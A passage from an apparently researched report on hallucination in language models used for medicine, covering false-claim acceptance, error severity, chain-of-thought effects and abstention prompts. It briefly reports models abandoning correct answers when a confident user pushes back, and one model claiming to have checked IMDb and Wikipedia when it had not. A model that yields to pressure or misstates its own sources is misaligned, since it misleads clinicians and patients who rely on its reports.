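| All three kinds | Ignoring it could have serious consequences | 34% |
| All three kinds | Many people support it | About 12% |

Larger models tended to accept fewer of the false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Gemma 3 4B accepted up to 64%, compared with 10.6% for GPT-4o.

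gpt-oss-20b was a clear exception to this pattern. Miller reports that it had the lowest practical susceptibility of any model in the study, although a *Lancet* commentary that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted as *Large language models and misinformation* gives that position to GPT-4o. The accounts may differ because the study also calculated a combined score, which rewarded models for recognising faulty arguments as well as rejecting false claims. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted no false claims at all, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. As with MiniCPM5-1B, a low error rate came from declining.

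According to the *Lancet* commentary, models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones. But MedGemma was much better than ordinary Gemma at recognising invented medical terms, so medical training doesn't always have this effect. These results are a good reason to test a medical model against the general model it started from before assuming it is safer.

GPT-4o accepted about one in ten false claims in the *Lancet Digital Health* study, but about half of the invented details in the vignette study. One likely reason is that the *Lancet Digital Health* prompts asked the model to look for errors, whereas in the vignette study it had to raise the problem unasked. gpt-oss-20b showed the same contrast on invented names. A hospital that uses a model to summarise notes or suggest treatment should therefore not rely on a test in which the prompt asks the model to look for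 errors.

The two studies also test different abilities. A model needs medical knowledge to reject cold milk as a treatment for bleeding, and larger models have more of it. Rejecting an invented blood protein depends more on treating an unfamiliar name as suspect, and size helped less with that in the tests of impossible programming requests. Size could therefore matter a good deal for false advice and much less for invented terms.

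### Why clinical wording makes false claims easier to accept

The 46% acceptance rate for discharge notes is five times the rate for social media. Klang attributes this to models treating confident medical language as true by default and responding more to how a claim is written than to whether it is correct. This would be a natural result of training to predict text. Recommendations written in the style of a discharge note are mostly sound, so the style is evidence that the next sentence will be sound too. On a discussion site, someone often disputes a false claim a few lines later. A model that learns these patterns will associate formal clinical prose with agreement and anecdotes with disagreement.

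However, the Reddit posts and the discharge notes differed in their claims as well as their wording. The Reddit myths were widely circulated rumours, so the models may have seen people debunk them many times during training. The false recommendations in the discharge notes were invented by physicians for the study, and some sounded harmless, such as avoiding citrus fruit before a laboratory test. They also appeared among genuine sentences from a real patient's record. Any of these differences could have made the models more likely to accept the false recommendations, and the study did not write the same myths in both styles to isolate the effect of wording.

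The added arguments allow a cleaner comparison because the claim stays the same. A senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by only about three percentage points, much less than the 37-point gap between discharge notes and social media. An appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by almost 20 points, perhaps because such phrases often introduce dubious claims. These results suggest that wording affects acceptance, but they don't show that authority alone explains the high rate for clinical notes.

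Authority may have more influence when a user argues with the model. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review of medical models that read images, describes EchoBench, a test in which a confident user asked the model to confirm a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Medical specialist models such as LLaVA-Med did so in more than 95%, partly because they generally failed to follow instructions. Users who claimed to be senior physicians swayed the models most.

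Accepting what a note says is sometimes right. If a doctor asks for a summary of a discharge note that recommends cold milk, a summary that includes the recommendation would count as correct in a test of faithfulness, while an answer that endorsed the milk as treatment would count as a hallucination in a planted-detail test. A useful summary would report the recommendation and question it, but a model can do this only if its instructions let it add to what the note says.

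### How serious the accepted errors are

The vignette study counted a passing remark that treated an invented sign as real the same as a treatment plan for an invented disease. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) measured how much this scoring can hide differences in severity. They put 100 orthodontics questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Forty-five of the questions contained an invented detail, such as a nonexistent brace system in a list of real ones.

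None of the five models is small, but the method would work for models of any size. Allaf and Ozcan sorted hallucinations by what a clinician might do after believing them, and a response could fall into more than one group.

| Possible consequence | Example | Share of 500 responses |
|---|---|---|
| A change in treatment | Instructions for a treatment protocol that does not exist | 13.0% |
| Wasted time or money | The specifications of a nonexistent brace | 19.6% |
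| Difficulty checking the answer | A reference that nobody can trace | 84.0% |
| Any of these, or another hallucination | | 89.8% |

The overall hallucination rate is about seven times the rate of errors that might change treatment, mainly because so many of the hallucinations came from references. In 78 responses, the only fault recorded was a reference that the checking software could not assess because its database request failed, which was not the model's mistake. Without these responses, the overall rate falls to 74.2%.

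References also had a large effect on the ranking. Claude hallucinated in 73% of its responses and Llama in 100%, but Llama gave 10.8 references per response and Claude 3.0. The databases had no record of 48.9% of Llama's references and 15.8% of Claude's. For errors that might change treatment, the five models' rates ranged from 10% to 16%, with no statistically significant difference between any two models. With only 100 questions, the test had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a real six-point gap, so it does not show that the models were equally safe.

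A planted-detail rate can exaggerate harm. Of the 225 responses to the 45 questions with invented content, the software found no expression of doubt in 175 (78%), but only 60 (27%) contained an error that might change treatment. Two studies could therefore report very different rates for the same answers, depending on which of these they measured.

The choice of invented details also affects how dangerous a model appears. Among questions with invented content, the rate of errors that might change treatment was 70% for skull measurements and the mechanics of moving teeth, but zero for case reports and landmark studies. Most inventions in the first group were concepts, equations or protocols, which the scoring rules classed as possible risks to treatment. Those in the second were people, trials and references, which the rules classed as obstacles to checking.

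These grades depend on judgement too. Allaf and Ozcan devised the groups themselves, after their main analysis, and no independent clinicians rated the responses for severity. They tried six boundaries for what counted as clinically important. The overall hallucination rate was higher than the rate of important errors with every boundary, but the ratio ranged from 2.1 to 7.9, so the size of the gap is less certain.

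### Accepting a falsehood and inventing one

A model that elaborates on a disease the user invented is still making things up, but this failure differs from inventing a disease in reply to an ordinary question. A model may invent a disease because it lacks a fact, in which case more knowledge would help, but it can elaborate on the user's invention even when it knows enough to object. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of requests for medical misinformation about drugs, found that models do not reliably resist illogical requests even when they know enough to recognise the flaw.

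The orthodontic results show how far apart the two rates can be. Errors that might change treatment appeared in 26.7% of responses to questions with invented content and in 1.8% of responses to the other questions. If *f* is the share of questions that contain a false premise, the overall rate of such errors is

*f* × 26.7% + (1 − *f*) × 1.8%

This gives 13% when *f* is 45%, as in the test, and about 2% when *f* is 1%. At 1%, ordinary questions account for almost nine-tenths of the errors. False premises cause more errors than ordinary questions only when they appear in more than about one question in 16. A hospital's error rate therefore depends as much on how often its prompts contain false premises as on how often the model accepts them.

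The 1.8% is probably too low, because the scoring software looked for invented protocols only in responses to questions that already contained something invented. Counting protocols that models made up in answer to ordinary questions would increase the share of errors that come from those questions.

GPT-5 accepted an invented detail in 65% of runs when the prompt contained one, but it rarely invented a drug or a reference in *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, where the cancer cases contained no planted details. Only one of the four expert raters reported any hallucinations. Most were small departures from accepted practice within plausible advice, such as giving zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, on a schedule that doctors use for osteoporosis but not for cancer. The other three experts called these outputs incorrect rather than hallucinated.

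This makes a planted-detail test a poor estimate of how often a model will mislead a clinician in ordinary use. It is better as a stress test, which is how Mount Sinai recommends using it before a hospital adopts a model. The result indicates how well the model protects against errors in the record. The hospital would also need to test the model on ordinary questions to find out how often it invents details when none have been planted.

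### Tests on medical records and forensic cases

Some studies have tested for hallucinations on tasks that a hospital might give a model running on its own server. They used collected records or cases rather than following a model in daily use, and defined hallucination in different ways.

*Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death analysis?* compared four cloud models with a local one, the 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The local model fabricated information in 23.3% of its reports, compared with 10.6% to 17.7% for the cloud models. Judging by the percentages, the local model produced only 30 reports, seven of them with fabrications. With so few reports, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 41%, so it may fabricate no more often than the others. Its rate of factual errors was similar to theirs (30.0%, compared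 with 24.8% to 31.9%).

*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* found that Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B hallucinated when removing patients' names and other identifying details from records, a task that should require no medical knowledge. Giving the models one or five worked examples did not eliminate the hallucinations. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed none. The small models' hallucinations included comments about the task and long strings of punctuation, which are faults of format rather than false statements about a patient. These faults could still spoil a record, but a simple program that compares the output with the original could catch many of them.

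An early pilot on intensive-care records from Ireland produced the opposite ranking. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* found four hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and none in those of Llama 2, an open-weight model. The evaluators considered all four minor, including a statement that two drugs for raising blood pressure were to stop after the patient left intensive care. Llama 2's summaries omitted important treatments while including minor ones, and because they were less complete, they contained fewer statements that could be wrong. When a new doctor takes over the patient's care, a missing treatment could be more dangerous than any of GPT-4's four errors.

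## What chain-of-thought prompting does to hallucination

Chain-of-thought prompting can only change how well a model uses the information it already has and how convincing its answer looks, because it adds no facts to the model's parameters and no documents to its prompt. On general knowledge tests, it usually produces more right answers but makes the remaining wrong ones harder to detect. In medicine, two large experiments reached nearly opposite results.

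### How written steps help and how they mislead

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, it must retrieve and combine every fact it needs before it produces the first word. Chain-of-thought prompting spreads this work over many tokens. Each step the model writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can build on earlier ones.

Suppose someone asks whether Marie Curie was alive when Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. Few texts state the answer directly, but a model that writes out steps might recall that Fleming discovered it in 1928 and Curie died in 1934, and conclude that she was alive. The steps replace one unfamiliar question with two familiar ones and a comparison of dates.

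Reasoning steps can also expose a contradiction. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) reports that LLaMA 2, answering without steps, stated that Marie Curie invented penicillin. With steps, it dropped the claim and wrote that she discovered radioactivity with Pierre Curie. The paper marks this answer as corrected, although Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity.

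Now suppose the model has not stored the year of Curie's death and writes 1924. The comparison of dates is still sound but gives the wrong answer. The model predicts every later token from text that contains the false date, and in most of its training text, later sentences agree with earlier ones. The reader also gets an orderly argument with dates, which looks more reliable than a bare "no".

If a chain of steps needs *k* facts and the model recalls each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

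*p*^*k*

With four facts, this is 81% for a model that recalls each fact 95% of the time, but only 41% for one that recalls each fact 80% of the time. The formula ignores mistakes that the model later corrects and wrong steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds risk when the model writes steps that the question doesn't need. A question that needs four facts is hard with or without written steps, but asking where someone was born requires only one. There is nothing to break into steps, and each extra detail the model writes is another chance to state something false.

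### Why small models once gained little

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. They put worked examples in the prompt and found that this clearly improved accuracy on problems such as arithmetic only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Another group showed the same year that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples.

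That size limit is mainly of historical interest now that developers train models to reason. In one common method, a model writes many solutions to a problem whose answer software can check, and training makes the solutions that reached the correct answer more likely. DeepSeek trained its large R1 model this way, then distilled it into much smaller models by training them on R1's solutions. A small model can learn useful habits from these solutions, such as splitting up a problem or checking a sum, without storing many new facts.

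This kind of training does not necessarily teach a model to abstain. In the *TruthRL* experiments, rewarding accuracy alone added more wrong answers than right ones.

### A large reduction measured against vague prompts

Anh-Hoang and colleagues report one of the largest reductions in hallucination from chain-of-thought prompting. Across five open-weight models, the average hallucination rate was 38.3% with vague prompts and 18.1% with chain-of-thought prompts.

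The paper's example prompts suggest that wording accounts for much of this gap. The sample vague prompt asks for more about "the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva". The sample chain-of-thought prompt includes the steps and ends by stating that the capital is Bern. If the other prompts resembled these, the experiment compared prompts that suggested a wrong answer with prompts that supplied the right one. Neither figure measures the effect of adding a request for steps to an ordinary, clear question.

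LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B are also old, both dating from 2023, and the newest small models have had much more training in reasoning. Anh-Hoang and colleagues tested each model on only 100 examples from each set of questions, so a measured rate of 18% for one model on one set would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 27%.

The paper's conclusions about prompts are also not fully consistent. One passage says that chain-of-thought and instruction prompts significantly reduced hallucination in all models, while another says that changing the type of prompt made only small differences. The discussion adds that when a model lacked the knowledge a question required, asking it to reason in steps sometimes produced a longer answer that was still wrong. This would be expected if reasoning in steps helps a model use the facts it has but cannot supply missing ones.

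### More right answers, weaker warning signs

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. They asked small open-weight models the same multiple-choice questions with and without written reasoning steps, and measured accuracy and how well errors could be detected from the models' token probabilities.

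The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and for an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made from Llama by distillation. ARC-Challenge tests school science, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and MMLU covers academic and professional subjects. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options, so a lower value means greater confidence. The table shows entropy multiplied by 100.

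| Model and test | Right, without → with steps | Entropy | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 24.0 → 6.6 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 26.3 → 13.5 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 46.9 → 21.4 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 67.7 → 4.9 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 82.6 → 5.5 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
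| DeepSeek, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 80.7 → 10.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Accuracy and confidence both rose in every row, but token probability became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The DeepSeek model's confidence is particularly misleading. With chain-of-thought prompting, its confidence in its science answers was higher than Llama's, although it got about five times as many of them wrong.

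The signal may be weaker partly because the steps corrected the errors that were easiest to detect. A model that gives two options similar probabilities may settle on the right one after some reasoning, while an error with a high probability remains. The AUROC would then fall even if the model's confidence in the remaining errors had not changed. Cheng and colleagues also looked at the questions that the models got wrong after writing steps. Without steps, the models tended to give their answers to these questions lower probabilities, but with steps, the probabilities were about as high as for answers in general. The steps therefore seem to have raised confidence in wrong answers as well as removing some errors.

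Chain-of-thought prompting would still be worthwhile for many users. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so Llama's errors fell from about 111 to 27. To do as well with direct answers, a detector would have to catch three-quarters of the 111 errors without rejecting any right answers. The prompting is less worthwhile for someone who uses a confidence cut-off to decide which answers a person should check, because a cut-off chosen for direct answers would let through too many of the remaining errors.

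Llama's MMLU scores are unusually high. Meta, which developed the model, reported about 73% on this test with written steps, compared with 91.6% here. The score of 97.7% on ARC-Challenge is also surprising, since the larger Qwen2.5 14B reached 92% in Shen's test. Cheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters and counted the most probable one as the answer, rather than having the model write a letter. Where there were written steps, they added them to the prompt first. This method avoids losing marks for badly formatted answers, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap of almost 19 points on MMLU, which the paper does not discuss. The direction of the changes is more credible than the exact scores, particularly because the DeepSeek model shows the same pattern at more ordinary levels of accuracy.

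### Facts that no list of options can suggest

Multiple-choice questions list the right answer among the options, so a model can reach it by ruling out the others. Cheng and colleagues also asked open questions from three datasets. PopQA includes many questions about little-known people and things, TriviaQA has quiz questions, and HaluEval is a hallucination test. They scored each answer twice, once by matching its text against the expected answer and once by comparing the meanings of the two. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores as percentages.

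| Questions | Text match, without → with steps | Similar meaning, without → with steps |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 30.3 → 35.1 | 48.6 → 65.3 |
| TriviaQA | 79.4 → 81.6 | 85.6 → 85.2 |
| HaluEval | 30.3 → 36.6 | 39.9 → 77.4 |

The steps improved the PopQA scores but hardly affected TriviaQA, probably because Llama can already recall most of the common facts in TriviaQA directly. When a question is about a little-known person, first writing down what it knows about them may help the model, because each detail gives it another cue for recalling the fact in question. The text-match score on PopQA was still only 35.1%, so the steps didn't help the model recall most of the facts it had been missing.

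The measured benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on the scoring method. On HaluEval, the gain is about 6 points when answers are scored by text match and more than 37 when they are scored by similarity of meaning. An answer can score higher on similarity by covering the right topic, and an answer with reasoning steps may cover more of it. Two people marked 150 of the responses by hand, and their marks correlated with the automatic scores at only 0.66 to 0.69. Neither automatic score separates abstentions from wrong answers, so a higher score could come partly from the model guessing more often.

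The wording of a chain-of-thought prompt can matter as much as whether one is used. On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers were truthful 65.7% of the time without steps and 65.9% with a simple instruction to think step by step. The rate rose to 74.2% with an instruction to identify which smaller problems the model had to solve first, and fell to 52.6% with an instruction to do as much as possible in each step.

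Cheng and colleagues then applied several methods of detecting hallucination to the longer answers. Detection performance fell in 440 (57%) of the 768 combinations of model, questions, prompt, scoring method and detector, and stayed the same or improved in the rest.

Asking a model for its confidence was among the methods that chain-of-thought prompting weakened most. For Llama's text-matched answers on PopQA, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.65 when the prompt included a simple request for steps. When asked for the title of the actor Walter Matthau's first film, a model claimed in its steps to rely on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", which it had not consulted. Its answer was still wrong, but its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

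Comparing repeated answers remained more reliable. When the film question was repeated, the right title, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in three of 15 answers in one test and one of 20 in another. These disagreements showed that the first answer was doubtful, however confident its wording. A laptop user who wants both written steps and a useful warning therefore has to generate several long answers.

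### Opposite results in medicine

An experiment using Med-HALT, a benchmark for medical hallucination, tested 11 models on seven tasks that involved medical reasoning or finding biomedical information. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons, after correction for multiple comparisons. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, which removed at least three-quarters of its errors.

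Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, found almost the reverse. They tested 95 models, from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 87 tasks using patient records, case reports and online consultations. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). Even strong models scored lower, with GPT-4o falling from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100.

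| | Med-HALT experiment | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Medical questions and searches for biomedical information | Real clinical text in nine languages |
| Prompt without steps | The question alone | An instruction to give only the answer |
| Measure | Responses free of hallucination | Match with the expected answer |
| Effect of steps | Fewer hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons | Lower scores for 86.3% of models |

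The difference seems more likely to come from the tasks and the scoring than from the choice of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about ten points in the Med-HALT experiment, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same generation, lost 1.6 points in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

Reasoning in steps should help with medical exam questions, which often require a model to recall several facts and connect them. Many of the record tasks only require the model to extract information already in the text, such as every drug and dose in a note, and put it in an exact format. Each time the model restates the note, it may alter or omit a detail. The two measures can also give different results for the same response. If a model finds three of five drugs and invents none, it has not hallucinated, but its answer is incomplete.

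Some of the losses that Wu and colleagues measured may not come from false statements. Their software has to extract the final answer from each response, so an unreadable or unfinished answer lowers the score even if everything in it is true. For one analysis, they used only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time when asked for steps, so other models presumably failed more often.

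### What goes wrong in the reasoning

Wu and colleagues also examined the written steps of four large models on three difficult tasks, one predicting whether a patient would die and two making a diagnosis. They used OpenAI's o3 model to flag responses containing a claim that neither the record nor medical knowledge supported. It flagged 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses, 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's and 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's as hallucinations.

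A clinical expert reviewed a sample of 200 and agreed with 97% of the hallucinations that o3 had marked. So o3 raised few false alarms, but the review did not measure how many hallucinations o3 missed. A common error was treating a past condition as current. The analysis covers only responses with written steps, so it can't show whether the steps increased or reduced hallucinations.

Longer reasoning went with larger drops in score. For each of four models, Wu and colleagues sorted the responses to each task into ten groups by length and compared their scores with those of direct answers to the same questions. GPT-4o scored about 5% lower than its direct answers in the group with the shortest reasoning and 15% lower in the group with the longest. For Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, the drop grew from about 5% to 22%. Difficult cases tend to produce longer reasoning, but direct-answer scores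 fell much less across the groups, so difficulty explains only part of the pattern.

The losses were smaller when the steps used more of the medical concepts in the record and fewer from outside it. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt", for platelet count, appeared more often in the steps that led to wrong answers. A hospital could use this to decide what to check first, for example by having software compare every number in the reasoning with the original record.

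In the Med-HALT experiment, physicians examined the hallucinations that remained and attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. Small models store fewer facts than leading ones, so missing knowledge probably causes a larger share of their errors.

### How much weaker and smaller models lose

Wu and colleagues divided the models into five groups by their scores when the prompt did not ask for reasoning steps. Asking for steps lowered scores by an average of 5.8% in the strongest group, and the loss grew steadily to 9.9% in the weakest. They conclude that reliable reasoning requires a more capable model.

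The pattern is less striking when the losses are measured in points, because the weaker models started with lower scores. Recalculated from the results for individual models, the average loss was 2.4 points in the strongest group and 1.9 in the weakest, and no group lost more than about 2.6. The weakest group's average percentage loss is also raised considerably by one model, BioMistral 7B, which lost almost half of its score. Without it, the average would be about 7.8%.

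The models are grouped by their performance on clinical text, not by size. The weakest group includes Meditron-70B, an older medical model, and the strongest includes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning. Small models vary widely in performance, as the table shows. Several of the scores without chain-of-thought prompting are midpoints of published ranges.

| Model | Without steps | With steps | Relative change |
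|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct, July 2025 version | 34.1 | 36.2 | +6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 | 29.4 | +1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.6 | 28.2 | −1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3 | 30.2 | −3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29.1 | 24.9 | −14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.1 | 29.9 | −15% |
| BioMistral 7B | 20.5 | 10.9 | −47% |

The margin of error on each score is a little under one point, so Llama and Gemma 3 4B may not have changed. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved more than any other model in the study. Small models therefore don't necessarily lose accuracy when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, but a model's size gives little indication of whether it will.

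The Med-HALT results are even less informative about small open-weight models. The 86.4% combines comparisons from all 11 models, including leading proprietary ones, so it is not an estimate for a model that runs on a laptop. The experiment also scored answers partly by their similarity in meaning to the correct answer, measured with a model trained on medical text. Such a model can give a high similarity score to two sentences that differ only in whether they name the left or the right kidney.

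### General models against medical ones

The Med-HALT experiment tested seven general models and four specialised in medicine. The median share of responses without hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma's results ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) repeats the two medians and also compares ordinary accuracy. The medical models scored 88.7% and the general ones 85.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might therefore choose a medical model without noticing that it hallucinates more. The paper suggests that training on a narrow range of clinical text gives a model strong priors about what it will find, while broader training leaves it better calibrated. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test it.

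The general models included some of the largest and most capable available, so this comparison can't show that medical training itself causes hallucination. A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it came from. In Wu and colleagues' results without written steps, MedGemma scored slightly higher than Gemma 3 at both 27 billion parameters (40.8 against 39.9) and 4 billion (about 29.4 against 28.6). But UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored about 20, against 29 for the general version. Whether medical training helps or harms seems to depend on how the developer does it, as it did with invented medical terms.

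A survey of 70 clinicians accompanied the Med-HALT experiment. Of those who answered, 91.8% said they had encountered medical hallucinations, and 84.7% thought these could harm patients. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 70, so some clinicians probably skipped questions. These answers don't show how often hallucinations occur or whether they have harmed anyone.

### Small reasoning models with thinking on and off

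In many recent small models, users can switch the built-in reasoning, often called thinking, on or off. The Qwen3 results from Wu and colleagues can be used to separate the effect of this built-in reasoning from the effect of asking for written steps. Some scores in the table are recalculated from the published differences and ranges.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, steps requested | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, steps requested |
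|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |

Switching thinking on raised the answer-only scores of all four models, and it helped the 4B and 8B models more than the larger two. The 8B model with thinking on scored slightly higher than the 32B model with it off. Among still smaller versions, the 0.6B model gained about five points and the 1.7B model about four. This is the opposite of the 2022 result, in which only very large models benefited from reasoning.

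All four models in the table scored lower when the prompt asked for steps on top of their built-in thinking. The model has already reasoned by then, so a second, visible analysis adds little and gives it more chances to contradict itself or break the required format. Anyone using such a model on patient records could try switching thinking on and asking only for the answer, rather than adding "think step by step" to the prompt.

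Reasoning training does not always help with clinical text. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 28.5 without a prompt to reason step by step, roughly the same as the original's 29.0. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 scored about 36, but its reasoning version scored only 10, possibly because the scoring software could not find usable answers in much of the output.

All of these tasks supply a text, so they do not test whether thinking improves answers from memory. Cheng and colleagues tested this on the distilled DeepSeek model. They switched thinking off by inserting an empty thinking passage before the answer. With thinking on, the model's text-match score rose from 16.1% to 22.1% on PopQA and from 61.8% to 63.2% on TriviaQA.

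The gain on PopQA may come partly from how the test was done. The model had learned to reason before answering, so forcing it to skip the reasoning could make it perform worse than a model trained to answer directly. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, without any written steps, scored 30.3% on PopQA and 79.4% on TriviaQA, well above the distilled model's scores even with thinking on. By this measure, learning to reason from a larger model's solutions did not improve the small model's recall of facts and may have reduced it. On the scores based on similar meaning, the distilled model was ahead on PopQA but behind on TriviaQA.

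On TruthfulQA, the share of the distilled model's answers judged truthful fell from 56.2% with thinking off to 21.2% with it on, which is a much more worrying result. The test counts non-committal replies as truthful, so a model can score lower just by answering more questions. But the share of informative answers rose only three points, from 94.9% to 97.9%, so this can explain only a small part of the fall.

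The model's reasoning may have led it to the common misconceptions that the questions are designed to elicit. The fall could also come from the grading. Cheng and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model to judge truthfulness, and it may have misjudged long answers that discussed a misconception before rejecting it. Their human markers did not check this judge. The result justifies testing a distilled model on misconceptions, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often the model states them until someone reads a sample of the answers.

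More reasoning can also make a model more cautious. In Jung and Gonen's test of invented terms and names, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less often at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. The questions had no right answers to recall, so the improvement came from detecting that the terms and names were invented.

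## Prompts that ask for caution, self-checking or a fixed format

A prompt can also tell a model when to decline, ask it to look for its own mistakes, or set the format of its answer. Like a request for written steps, these instructions add no facts. They can still reduce false statements, as the one-line warning did in the planted-detail tests, if the model withholds or corrects its wrong answers. However, many studies count only correct answers, and a model can raise that count by guessing more often.

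### Permission to say "I don't know"

The simplest instruction lets the model decline to answer. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the wording "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" and a stricter version, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". The tests used 500 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, and 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of each model's training.

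| Instruction added to the question | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 55% |
| "I abstain" line | 54% |
| Scoring rule that favours abstaining below 75% confidence | 20% |
| The same scoring rule and the "I abstain" line | 91% |

With the last combination, the models answered about nine questions in 100 and got roughly 84% of those right. When Moon told them never to abstain, they got about 47 in 100 right and 53 wrong. Compared with that, the combination removed about 97% of the false answers, but also about five-sixths of the right ones. OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions, although it answered 32% of those correctly when it was not allowed to abstain.

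In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and it answered only 0.2% of PopQA questions. A small model that can't identify which questions to decline may decline almost all of them. Size alone doesn't determine how often a model declines. Given Moon's scoring rule and "I abstain" line, Qwen3 8B declined 91% of questions and Granite 3.3 8B declined 41%.

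When a prompt offers a way to decline, a model can also choose it for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic questions. Three models, two of them proprietary, chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect.

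When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had declined. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that could solve about a third of these questions and guessed the rest would get the same score. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable. On four-option medical exam questions, the models chose "Unknown" at most 2.5% of the time.

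### Stated penalties for errors

A prompt that states a penalty is more demanding because the model has to estimate its chance of being right, work out what the scoring rule implies, and act on the result. Moon used a rule from Kalai and colleagues that begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and gives an abstention 75% of the credit for a right answer.

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should make a model decline more often. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the small models declined 93% of questions at the lower threshold and 92% at the higher one. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points when the threshold rose. One version made contradictory decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. Including the line changed the models' behaviour far more than changing the penalty for an error did.

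Poor self-knowledge is only part of the explanation. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only about three points.

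Leading models have the same weakness. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 of them on mathematics, science and medical questions and reports abstention rates near zero whether the stated penalty was 1 point or 100.

The wording of a prompt that sets a confidence threshold can matter more than the threshold itself. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes one such prompt that worked for GPT-4o but had little effect on Gemma 3 27B. Of 20 paraphrases tested, 13 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. Abstention learned in training can be just as sensitive to wording. After Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to abstain, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to at least 93%.

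Zong and colleagues had more success by combining several instructions. Their prompt asked for an answer and a confidence score, and told the model it would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also listed principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". The table gives Llama 3 8B's results on PopQA, with the shares of right and wrong answers recalculated from the published rates.

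| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Error share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 31% | 66% | 68% |
| Combined instructions | 22% | 23% | 52% |

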